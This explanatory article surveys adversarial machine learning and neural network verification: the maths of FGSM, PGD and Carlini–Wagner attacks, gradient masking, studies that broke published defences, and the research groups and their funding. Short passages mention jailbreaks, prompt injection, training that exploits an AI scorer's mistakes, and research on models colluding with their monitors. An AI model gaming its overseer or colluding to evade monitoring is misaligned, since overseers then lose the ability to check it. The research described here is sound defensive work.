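# Academic research on the robustness and verification of neural networks, and what it contributes to AI safety

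## Adversarial inputs, specifications and the safety concern behind them

A neural network is a program that developers train instead of writing by hand. They choose its general form, and an automatic procedure adjusts its numerical parameters (the weights) until its outputs match a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. This method works well for recognising objects in photographs, filtering email and producing text. But a network that is right on nearly every ordinary input can still be wrong on one that somebody has altered on purpose, and reading the weights seldom shows which inputs will cause errors.

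Two academic fields deal with this problem. Adversarial machine learning studies how people can make a model fail by choosing its inputs or tampering with its training data, and how developers can defend against such attacks. Neural network verification uses methods developed for proving properties of software and hardware to prove that a network cannot fail in some precisely stated way. Much of the basic vocabulary of both fields comes from work on image classifiers.

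### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a label. For a greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, the list has 784 entries, one for the brightness of each pixel. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a simple non-linear step to them, often replacing negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces a score for each possible label, and the network returns the label with the highest score. In this section, f(x) is the label that the network gives to an input x. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives the full definition.

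An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that labels a picture of a panda correctly, then gives a different label to a second picture that looks identical to the human eye. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made tiny changes to photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had labelled correctly. In the examples they printed, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

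Researchers define "tiny" precisely by choosing a measure of distance and a limit, ε. The perturbation ball around an input x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. Under one common measure, ℓ∞, the distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under the Euclidean measure, ℓ2, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly within the same limit.

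A common limit for photographs is ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞, which *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives as its example of a simple threat model. The denominator is 255 because computers store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one step is 1/255 after rescaling to the range from 0 to 1. The attacker may move every value in the picture up or down by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range. For example, a value of 128 can end up anywhere between 120 and 136.

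### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that changes of this size matter mainly because deep networks behave too linearly, whereas earlier speculation had blamed their extreme non-linearity. Their explanation needs only school arithmetic, and it applies even to a plain weighted sum if it has enough inputs.

Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, with weights of either 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may change each input by up to 8/255, or about 0.0314. The attacker can increase the score the most by raising every input with a positive weight and lowering every input with a negative weight. Each change adds only about 0.000314 to the score, but together they add about 0.314. In general, the largest possible shift is ε × m × n, where ε is the largest change allowed to each input, m is the average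 size of a weight, and n is the number of inputs.

Now suppose the changes have the same size but random signs. Most of them cancel out. The average shift is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is ε × m × √n, or about 0.01. The worst-direction shift is √1000, or about 32, times as large. If the original score cleared the decision threshold by 0.2, the deliberate change flips the label, while a random change would have to land about 20 standard deviations from its average to do the same. This ratio grows with the size of the input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, and for a weighted sum of them with equal-sized weights, the ratio is about 388.

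Goodfellow and colleagues checked the argument on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits altered in the worst direction with ε = 0.25. That limit is far larger than 8/255, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read the altered versions easily. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that their building blocks behave linearly enough for the same effect to appear. Attacks that treat a deep network as if it were linear need little computation, and they succeeded against the networks tested. This may not be the whole explanation. Twelve years later, Rando and colleagues wrote that the field had still struggled to understand fully why these vulnerabilities exist.

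### Average-case and worst-case reliability

The arithmetic also shows why ordinary testing misses the problem. Developers normally measure a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, a sample of typical inputs kept out of training. This measures average-case reliability, which is how often the model is right on the kind of input it usually gets. Worst-case reliability requires that the model not fail on any input in a given set.

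A network can be very accurate on ordinary test inputs and have no robustness to adversarial ones. One of the small digit classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues trained got 1.54% of its test digits wrong. Random noise of size 0.1 on the training digits, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of them. Deliberate changes with an average size of only 0.065 reduced its accuracy on the same training digits to zero. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable and yet lie close to virtually every ordinary input, much as the rational numbers are dense among the reals. They said that they did not have a deep understanding of how often such inputs occur.

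The kind of reliability a user needs depends on where the inputs come from. Average-case accuracy on noisy pictures is a reasonable guide if the noise is slight and comes from the camera, with nobody tampering. It is a poor guide if somebody gains from the model's mistakes and can search for them, because that person will not send average inputs.

### What the attacker knows and may do

A claim that a model withstands attack is meaningful only with a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first released in 2013) calls these components the adversary's knowledge, capability and goal, and most later work follows some version of that scheme.

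Attackers' knowledge of a model can range from complete to slight. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including the trained weights. Few real attackers know this much, but assuming they do lets a developer estimate the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and look at the labels or scores that come back. Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns* that even this attacker knows something about the model, since anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that its developers trained it on pictures of animals.

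An attacker who doesn't have a model's weights can train a substitute on similar data, build adversarial examples against the substitute and send them to the real target. Szegedy and colleagues tested how well such examples transfer by splitting a set of digits in half and training separate networks on each half. They took changes that fooled a network from the first half, enlarged them to size 0.1, and fed the altered digits to a network from the second half. That network got 43% of them wrong, compared with 2.7% under random noise of the same size. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives some protection, but little that a developer could rely on.

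An attacker's capability is what they can alter. Some attackers can poison the training data, while others can only change the inputs to a trained model. The application usually limits them further. A spammer can add words to a message, but the message must still advertise the product, and someone hiding malicious code in a PDF file can add content more easily than remove it.

The perturbation ball is a crude stand-in for limits of this kind. It leaves out a sticker on a road sign or a photograph taken at an angle, since either changes many pixels by a lot. Rando and colleagues describe robustness inside the ball as necessary but not sufficient. A model that fails under invisible changes is certainly not robust, but one that passes may still fail under other changes. The ball is precise, though, so two research groups can test different defences against exactly the same attacker and compare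 the results.

### Turning "no bad input" into a formula

Proving that a program is correct requires a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are allowed for which inputs. Specifications are hard to write for image classifiers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a network that labels animals. The network is correct if it labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats, but stating this mathematically would require defining which arrays of pixels show a dog, and anyone who had that definition could probably classify the images without the network.

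Researchers get round this by specifying something weaker that they can write down. The usual choice is local robustness. A network f is locally robust at an input x, for a limit ε, if

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs under the chosen measure. In words, every input in the perturbation ball around x gets the same label as x. An input in the ball that gets a different label is a counterexample, and it is also an adversarial example if the label of x was right.

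The formula is weaker than it may look because it compares the network only with itself. A network that labels a cat "dog" throughout the ball satisfies it, and so does one that answers "dog" to every input. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) therefore replaces f(x) with the true label, which rules out both cases as long as the input has been labelled correctly. The property is also local, so a proof for one photograph does not establish it for another. Requiring it at every possible input would make no sense, because a chain of small steps connects any two images, and a network that never changed its label within a small step would give every image the same label.

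Most of the practical difficulty comes from requiring the property to hold for all inputs in the ball. A single counterexample refutes the property, but failing to find one does not prove it, because the ball contains far too many inputs to try one by one. Huang and colleagues use this to distinguish verification, which must provide a guarantee with its answer, from testing and attack, which need not. Providing that guarantee takes a great deal of computation, and the methods in their survey that did so either worked only on small networks or computed approximate bounds.

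Local robustness is one of many specifications. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the general form as a pair of conditions, where the output must satisfy the second whenever the input satisfies the first. Bollig lists other specifications that can be written in a similar logical language, such as requiring that a loan decision stay the same when only the applicant's gender changes, or that a small network give the same answers as the large one it replaces.

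### Early history

The first systematic work on adversarial inputs concerned spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. A standard filter of the time, which adds up the evidence from individual words, missed 94 of the 481 spam messages in a test collection. When a simulated spammer could insert up to 20 well-chosen words into each message, it missed all 481. A second filter, built to anticipate the spammer's best strategy, missed only 93.

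That recovery depended on the generous assumption that each side knew the other's parameters. When the researchers ran the game for more rounds, the two sides never reached an equilibrium. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek soon called perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied an attacker who first has to reverse-engineer the filter.

Research on verification started separately and with much more modest aims. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010) showed how to prove safety properties of simple layered networks. The method replaced the network with a coarser description that a logic solver could handle, built so that if the description was safe, the network was too. The survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) dates the field from this paper.

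In 2013 Biggio and colleagues presented a general method for evading linear and non-linear classifiers, including neural networks, and used it to get past detectors of malicious PDF files. That December, Szegedy and colleagues reported the same weakness in the deep networks that had just transformed image recognition, and it was this paper that brought many researchers into the field. By 2017 Biggio and Roli had counted more than 150 papers on the subject in two years. They also complained that many newcomers thought the field began in 2014 and were rediscovering things that spam and malware researchers already knew.

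### Two safety concerns

The first reason for this research is that deployed models fail. Spam and malware filters have always had opponents with money at stake. Errors are more serious in the vision systems of cars. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard-camera image in which changing one pixel makes the classifier see a red traffic light as green, and they mention modern cars that misread a road sign after somebody altered the digit 3 on it. They concede that the traffic-light case is arguably artificial, and it would be dangerous only in a car with no fallback. Language models also fail in new ways, including jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce what its developer forbids, and prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document divert the model from its user's request.

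The second concern is about much more capable systems that would act on their own for long stretches or oversee the work of other AI systems. With these systems, a training process could play the role of the attacker. Suppose a developer uses one model to score the outputs of another and trains the second model to get high scores. Training then searches for outputs that the scorer rates highly, including any it rates highly by mistake. An overseer that is accurate on typical outputs could fail badly under that kind of search, for the same reason that the digit classifiers did. A small version of this risk is already present in research that uses language models to judge whether text is harmful. Rando and colleagues note that these judges may themselves be vulnerable to attack.

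It is much less clear that the tools for the first concern fit the second. With images, researchers can at least use the perturbation ball to define the same precise question. Rando and colleagues observe that a language model should never produce harmful text, whatever the input, so there is no natural ball. They also observe that "harmful" has no formal definition to use as the specification's output condition.

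## The research groups, their funding and their ties to AI companies

Much of the academic work on these problems comes from small university groups, often one professor with a few doctoral students. Some groups work on attacks and defences, and others write verifiers, which are programs that try to prove properties of networks. The table lists 17 groups, starting with those best known for attacks and defences. Most of the names on the verification side come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a report on an annual contest between verifiers.

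| Institution | Leading researchers | Main line of work | Best-known tool or benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH Zurich (SPY Lab) | Florian Tramèr | Attacks on language models and agents; privacy | AgentDojo, a test of AI agents under attack |
| Carnegie Mellon | Zico Kolter, Aditi Raghunathan | Robust training; why attacks carry over between models | GCG, an automatic search for jailbreaks |
| Tübingen | Matthias Hein | Robust and explainable learning, with its theory | AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on image classifiers |
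| UC Berkeley | David Wagner, Dawn Song | Security of machine learning | The Carlini–Wagner attack |
| MIT | Aleksander Madry (founder of the group) | Adversarial training | PGD, the attack used in most adversarial training |
| Toronto and the Vector Institute | Nicolas Papernot | Security and privacy of machine learning | CleverHans, a library of attacks |
| UCLA | Cho-Jui Hsieh | Verification; trustworthy agents | α,β-CROWN (joint) |
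| Liverpool | Xiaowei Huang | Verification, testing and statistical guarantees | DLV, DeepConcolic |
| Illinois (Urbana-Champaign) | Huan Zhang | Bound propagation | α,β-CROWN (joint) |
| Stanford | Clark Barrett | Logic solvers for networks; safe controllers | Marabou (joint) |
| Hebrew University | Guy Katz | Logic solvers for networks | Marabou (joint) |
| George Mason | ThanhVu Nguyen | Logic solvers for networks | NeuralSAT |
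| TU Munich | Matthias Althoff | Networks that control physical systems | CORA |
| Vanderbilt | Taylor Johnson | Networks that control physical systems | NNV |
| Stony Brook | Stanley Bak | Exact analysis of simple layered networks | nnenum |
| CEA List, France | Augustin Lemesle, Julien Lehmann, Tristan Le Gall | Program analysis applied to networks | PyRAT |
| RWTH Aachen | Christopher Brix, Konstantin Kaulen | Comparing verifiers | The VNN-COMP evaluations |

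Several other groups produced methods that later researchers built on. Battista Biggio's group at Cagliari did the early work on evading malware detectors. Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich developed DeepPoly, a bound propagation method, and the Stony Brook team has since added a similar method to nnenum. Before moving to Liverpool, Huang worked at Oxford, where Marta Kwiatkowska led research on verification.

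### How the two communities differ

Most researchers who attack models come from computer security and machine learning. Tramèr wrote his doctorate at Stanford under the cryptographer Dan Boneh. In his Foresight Institute biography, *Florian Tramer*, he describes his subject as the worst-case behaviour of language models. His laboratory, the SPY Lab, often designs attacks to test how badly a system can perform.

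Verification researchers more often trained in logic, programming languages or control engineering. Huang's University of Liverpool profile lists many earlier papers on logics of strategy and knowledge, and on model checking, which tests whether a description of a system's behaviour satisfies a logical formula. Verification tools also draw on these fields. NeuralSAT follows the design of SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints has a solution. PyRAT uses abstract interpretation, a software analysis technique that computes a set certain to contain every output a program could produce.

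The two communities also meet in different places. Attack researchers publish at machine-learning conferences, such as the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and at security conferences. The programme for a two-day AI security meeting in June 2026 lists university speakers alongside staff of Palo Alto Networks and Perplexity AI, with Tramèr chairing one session (Stanford Security Lab, 2026). Verification researchers go to Computer-Aided Verification (CAV), a long-established conference on proving properties of hardware and software, and to the smaller Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV) held alongside it. The organisers of VNN-COMP present its results at SAIV. To reach a wider audience, they also ran a half-day session in January 2026 at AAAI, a general AI conference, where they taught newcomers to submit tools and test problems.

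The larger difference is over what counts as evidence. Attack researchers trust a defence provisionally, while it survives strong adaptive attacks, and a single successful attack refutes it. They have learned to distrust results reported by a defence's own inventors. Rando and colleagues note that the original evaluations of some defences for language models overestimated the defences' robustness. Anyone could repeat the tests on image classifiers, because automatic attacks found more effective adversarial inputs than people did. With language models, human experts still find the strongest attacks, so the result of a test depends partly on who carries it out.

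Verification researchers want an answer that covers every input, and they penalize wrong answers heavily. In the VNN-COMP competition, each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether it proves the specification or finds a counterexample, and nothing if it runs out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing would gain points on average only if more than 93.75% of the guesses were right.

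This scoring can miss false proofs. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no equally simple check for a claimed proof, and usually nobody knows the right answer beforehand. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept the reported violation if its counterexample works, and the claimed proof if it doesn't. So a tool that wrongly reports a proof loses points only if a competitor finds a counterexample. Confidence in a proof therefore depends partly on other people having tried to refute it, even in the community with the stricter standard.

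Some researchers work on both attacks and guarantees. Huang's group published DLV, one of the first verifiers for deep networks, in 2017, and has also published poisoning attacks and attacks on text classifiers. Kolter helped develop both randomised smoothing, which gives a statistical guarantee, and the GCG attack on language models. Verification tools also combine the two approaches. Vanderbilt's NNV first samples inputs in search of a counterexample, and attempts a proof only if it finds none.

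Huang's account of his career suggests why a verification group might move towards the other community. He calls exact verification the gold standard, but says it does not scale to the networks companies deploy. His group moved on to tighter theoretical bounds, which were still loose for large models, and then to statistical guarantees, which he calls "the practical sweet spot". It now also builds guardrails for language models and estimates the probability of rare failures.

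### Who pays for the work

The American grant-maker Open Philanthropy funded many of the groups that study attacks and defences, as part of its programme on risks from advanced AI. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The table below lists its grants to individual researchers. The award date for the University of Southern California comes from *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*, published by Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy.

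| Recipient | Amount | Funder's record |
|---|---|---|
| MIT (Aleksander Madry) | $1,430,000 over three years | Open Philanthropy |
| Tübingen (Wieland Brendel) | $590,000 over three years | Open Philanthropy |
| Tübingen (Matthias Bethge) | $575,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Berkeley (David Wagner) | $330,000 over three years | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Berkeley (Dawn Song) | $330,000 over three years | Open Philanthropy |
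| Carnegie Mellon (Zico Kolter) | $330,000 over three years | Open Philanthropy |
| Southern California (Robin Jia) | $320,000 over three years, from August 2021 | Good Ventures |
| Tübingen (Matthias Hein) | $300,000 over three years | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Santa Cruz (Cihang Xie) | $114,000, after a first grant in January 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Berkeley (Aditi Raghunathan, then a postdoctoral researcher) | $87,829 | Open Philanthropy |
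| ETH Zurich (Florian Tramèr) | $130,000 | Open Philanthropy |

The first ten grants funded research on robustness and total about $4.4 million. The three to Tübingen total $1,465,000, slightly more than the single grant to MIT. These sums are modest by AI standards. The $114,000 for Santa Cruz covered the salaries and other costs of two graduate students, and Wagner, Song and Kolter each received about that much per year.

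Open Philanthropy's interest later shifted to language models. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), it offered roughly $40 million over five months, in grants that would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. In the section on adversarial machine learning, it asked for work on jailbreaks, backdoors, ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and tests of systems meant to contain a misbehaving AI. It also asked for alternatives to adversarial training, on the grounds that adversarial training had failed to produce agents that reliably avoid goals their developers did not intend.

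The call's 21 research areas do not include the formal verification of neural networks. The closest section, "Trust from first principles", was for research on estimating how often a model will do something very bad when the event is too rare to catch by sampling. This is close to the current work of Huang's group on rare failures. A verification researcher could apply, but would probably have to change research topic first.

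Recent grants follow the same pattern. Hsieh is among the recipients of funding from Coefficient Giving, according to a UCLA laboratory's March 2026 notice, *Thanks, Coefficient Giving, for supporting our research on trustworthy Agents!*. Faculty at Ohio State have received over $800,000 for work on topics such as language models that collude with the systems monitoring them, according to the university's *Event Recap*. The other large private funder is Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program* describes a project on why attacks developed for one model also work on others, an effect that Szegedy and colleagues first measured on digit classifiers. Tramèr is also in the foundation's programme on trustworthy AI, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Florian Tramèr*.

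Governments pay for more of the work on proof and certification. Huang coordinates RobustifAI, a €9.3 million project funded by the European Union from 2025 to 2028. Its 18 partners in 11 countries include Katz's group at the Hebrew University, and an equal split would give each partner about €500,000. The project combines logical methods with machine learning and tests the results on self-driving cars, robots that care for patients, and centres that monitor computer networks for attacks. The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, also funds Huang to estimate how often jailbreaks will work on AI agents and how often the agents will deceive people.

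The EU also funds the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), a network that Mario Fritz coordinates from CISPA, a German research centre for information security. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed research on proving the safety of whole systems.

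### Moves to companies and spin-offs

The attack and defence groups have close personal ties to the companies whose models they study. Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, who work at Anthropic, wrote their 2026 ICML paper with Tramèr and Jie Zhang of ETH Zurich. Rando still gives an ETH address for correspondence. Carlini did his doctorate under Wagner at Berkeley and worked at Google before he joined Anthropic. Madry went to OpenAI in 2023 to lead a team that assesses dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI appointed Kolter to its board in August 2024.

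Researchers have also started companies. In 2024 Tramèr co-founded Invariant Labs, a Zurich company that works on the security of AI agents, and became its academic adviser. AgentDojo, a benchmark that Invariant built with ETH Zurich, won $50,000 in a contest for tests of AI safety, according to Invariant Labs' *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025). The software-security company Snyk has since bought Invariant, according to Humantic AI's *Florian Tramèr*, which is an entry on a site that aggregates professional profiles, not a company announcement. One of Tramèr's doctoral students, Edoardo Debenedetti, works for another start-up, the AI Sequrity Company, while he finishes his thesis on the security of machine learning.

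Verification groups have different industrial partners. RobustifAI's partners include Siemens, the aircraft-parts maker Collins Aerospace and the defence and aerospace company Thales. Huang contributes to technical standards for AI in aviation, and Britain's defence laboratory funded his group's work on an autonomous underwater vehicle. These organisations build or regulate machines that need an argument that they are safe enough before they go into service, so proofs about small networks are directly useful to them. In most places, a company can release a chatbot without a certificate, and chatbot models are far too large for the exact verification methods.

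### What the ties give and what they may cost

The main benefit a university researcher gets from a tie to an AI company is access to its models. Outsiders can use many of the most influential language models only through an interface that accepts and returns text. The developers update these models without announcement and may filter their inputs or outputs. Rando and colleagues point out that an outsider often can't tell which version they are testing, so another group may be unable to repeat the result a month later. Testing from outside also shows little about what happens inside the model. An employee can, in principle, keep a fixed copy and examine its weights.

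The other gain is computing power, which the two communities need to different degrees. Studying large language models costs enough that Open Philanthropy's 2025 call offered grants specifically for model access and cloud computing. VNN-COMP, by contrast, runs every tool on a single rented machine, and the graphics processors on offer have at most 24 gigabytes of memory. An ordinary university department can afford verification research on this scale. Such research depends on companies mainly for software, since four of the seven tools ranked in 2025 use the paid packages Gurobi or MATLAB for at least some problems. This makes the results less convenient to reproduce, but the vendors have no stake in whether a particular network turns out to be safe.

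An AI company does have such a stake. It decides what its employees may study and publish, and it can withdraw an outside researcher's access. A professor who advises a security start-up has a financial interest in which defences look good, and may also have designed the benchmark that ranks them. These are reasons for caution, but they don't show that a tie has changed a finding. Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacking and defending language models is not making meaningful progress, a conclusion that a developer would have little reason to pay for. But they are criticising the research field, and publishing a serious weakness in an employer's newest product would be a harder test of an employee's independence.

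Researchers can have conflicts of interest without ties to a company. Six of the eleven people who wrote the VNN-COMP 2025 report also belonged to competing teams, which took second, fourth, fifth and sixth place. Competitors also voted on which sets of problems would count in the main ranking. Because the field is so small, excluding all competitors from running the contest may leave few qualified people to do it.

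The organisers limit the damage with rules that leave little to judgement. Every tool runs through the same automatic procedure on hardware of equal cost, teams must fix their settings before the final problems become public, and anyone can rerun a counterexample. Research on language models has fewer safeguards of this kind, partly because it lacks an agreed test of success. Tramèr's $130,000 grant from Open Philanthropy funds one attempt to build such a safeguard, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can design attacks that break published defences. If they can, a journal or customer could test a defence without relying on its inventors or on the few experts who now attack defences by hand.

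## The view that robustness must be measured by attack

On this view, a defence is only as good as its result against the strongest attack anyone has found. Carlini, Wagner, Tramèr, Hein and Biggio all hold some version of it, as do Anish Athalye, who worked on attacks at MIT, and Francesco Croce, who worked with Hein at Tübingen. They measure a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack within a stated perturbation ball. Readers can't tell from a high figure alone whether few adversarial examples exist or the attack was bad at finding them.

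The main argument for this view is the field's record. Researchers repeatedly broke new defences whose designers had reported high robust accuracy, often using methods that were already well known. The original tests had missed adversarial examples that were there all along.

### How an attack searches for errors

An attacker first needs a number, called the loss, that rises as the network gets closer to a mistake. The network produces a score z_i for each label i, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities:

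p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)),

where K is the number of labels. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, L(x, y) = −log p_y, where y is the true label. It is about 0.01 when the network gives the true label a probability of 99%, and about 4.6 when it gives 1%. The attacker's problem is to

maximise L(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient of the loss, ∇L, which lists the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. Any standard software package can do this, because training uses the same calculation on the weights instead of the pixels.

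The fast gradient sign method, which comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, uses the gradient once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the worst possible change if the model is a weighted sum, but in a deep network the gradient at x may not accurately predict the loss at the edge of the ball.

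Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry's group made standard, therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Under ℓ∞ the rule is

x_(i+1) = Proj(x_i + α · sign(∇L(x_i, y))),

where α is the step size and Proj moves any point that has left the perturbation ball back to the nearest point inside it. Suppose a pixel starts at 128 and may change by at most eight. With steps of three, it goes to 131, then 134, then 137, which the projection cuts back to 136. The attack usually starts from a random point in the ball, and evaluators often repeat it from several starting points, because different starts can lead to different adversarial examples.

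PGD can still fail if the gradient of the loss is zero. Suppose there are two labels, with scores of 3 and 0, so that the first has a probability of about 95%. Multiplying both scores by 100 changes none of the network's decisions, but the second label's probability falls to about 10⁻¹³⁰, which a computer normally rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy then becomes zero too, and PGD has no direction to move in. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published defence for which almost every entry of the gradient was zero. They got a much more accurate estimate of its robustness just by dividing its scores by a constant.

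Carlini and Wagner's margin loss avoids most of this trouble by using the scores directly:

CW(x, y) = (highest score among the wrong labels) − z_y.

If the true label scores 9 and the best wrong label scores 7, the loss is −2. It becomes positive exactly when a wrong label scores higher than the true one, and its gradient does not shrink just because the network is confident. Croce and Hein ran the same search with each loss on 43 defended models, and the average robust accuracy was 54.0% with cross-entropy and 49.5% with the margin loss. Carlini and Wagner also made the search look for the smallest change that causes an error. Their attack maximises the loss minus a penalty on the size of the change, and adjusts the penalty until the attack only just succeeds.

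### Gradient masking

A defence masks its gradients when it deprives the attacker of a useful gradient without removing the adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can do this and how an attacker can get around each.

Some defences contain a step that has no usable gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. A very small change to the pixel usually alters none of the digits, so the gradient is zero. A slightly larger change does alter a digit and can still mislead the network. In Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, the attacker runs the network normally to get its output, but replaces such a step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

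Other defences use randomness, for example by resizing the image by a random amount before classifying it, so that a gradient computed for one size misleads the attacker about the next. The attacker gets around this by averaging the gradient over many random draws at every step, a method called Expectation over Transformation. A third group cleans the image by passing it through a long loop of calculations, which makes the gradient vanish or explode on the way back. The attacker can often avoid the loop by rewriting the problem in new variables.

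Masking is easy to overlook, because a masked model and a robust one both give high robust accuracy under PGD. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspicious:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one, although the iterative attack can search more thoroughly.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples in a ball where the gradient-based attack finds none.
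- Raising ε does not raise the attack's success rate.
- An attack with no limit on ε still fails on some inputs, although it could replace the whole picture with one of something else.

Each result means that the search failed, since a better search would have done at least as well. One defence built from many small classifiers shows how useful the checks are. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. At that limit an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so with ten equally common labels no classifier can be right more than 10% of the time. The designers had cited the same set of results as evidence that the defence did not rely on masking.

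### The studies of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues checked how common the problem was among defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Nine papers claimed white-box robustness without proving it, and seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients. Under the threat model each paper used, the new attacks broke six of these seven defences completely and the other partly.

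Some of the drops were large. The designers of a defence based on random resizing had reported 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, under their strongest attack. They had dismissed an attack over more random choices as computationally impossible, but averaging over the random choices brought the accuracy to zero. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training (training a model on adversarial examples generated against it) fell from 80% to 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The defences in the two papers that withstood the attacks both used adversarial training. The stronger one, from Madry's group, kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255.

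The study helped establish the adaptive attack as the standard test. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, with knowledge of how it works, after its designers have fixed every detail. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an evaluation of this kind, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether these better-tested defences were robust. They chose 13 from ICLR and two other leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported every result. Their attacks got past all 13. The table shows six of the defences, all tested on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞.

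| Defence | Limit ε | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 8/255 | about 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (generative version) | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

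The other seven included detectors, which try to reject adversarial inputs instead of classifying them correctly. One supposedly caught 71.4% of attacks. Its designers had noticed that adversarial examples from standard attacks react unusually to random noise. Tramèr and colleagues built examples whose scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class, and the detector caught none of them.

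Few of these attacks needed new techniques. The ensemble-diversity defence trains several networks to disagree about the wrong labels, and its designers had attacked it with only ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size cut its accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 50 steps cut it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%. Using three random starts per image cut it to 7%. PGD failed on the remaining images, so the researchers switched to an attack that starts from a distant misclassified image and works back towards the original. This cut accuracy to 5%, and repeating the attack a few times cut it to 0%.

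Two results in the table are worse than they look. Adversarial training alone gives the network used in ME-Net over 40% robust accuracy, so adding the defence made the network less robust. The same happened with k-Winners Take All, and with thermometer encoding in 2018. The extra component probably hampers the attack used during training as well as the one used in testing, so the model trains on weak adversarial examples and doesn't learn to resist strong ones.

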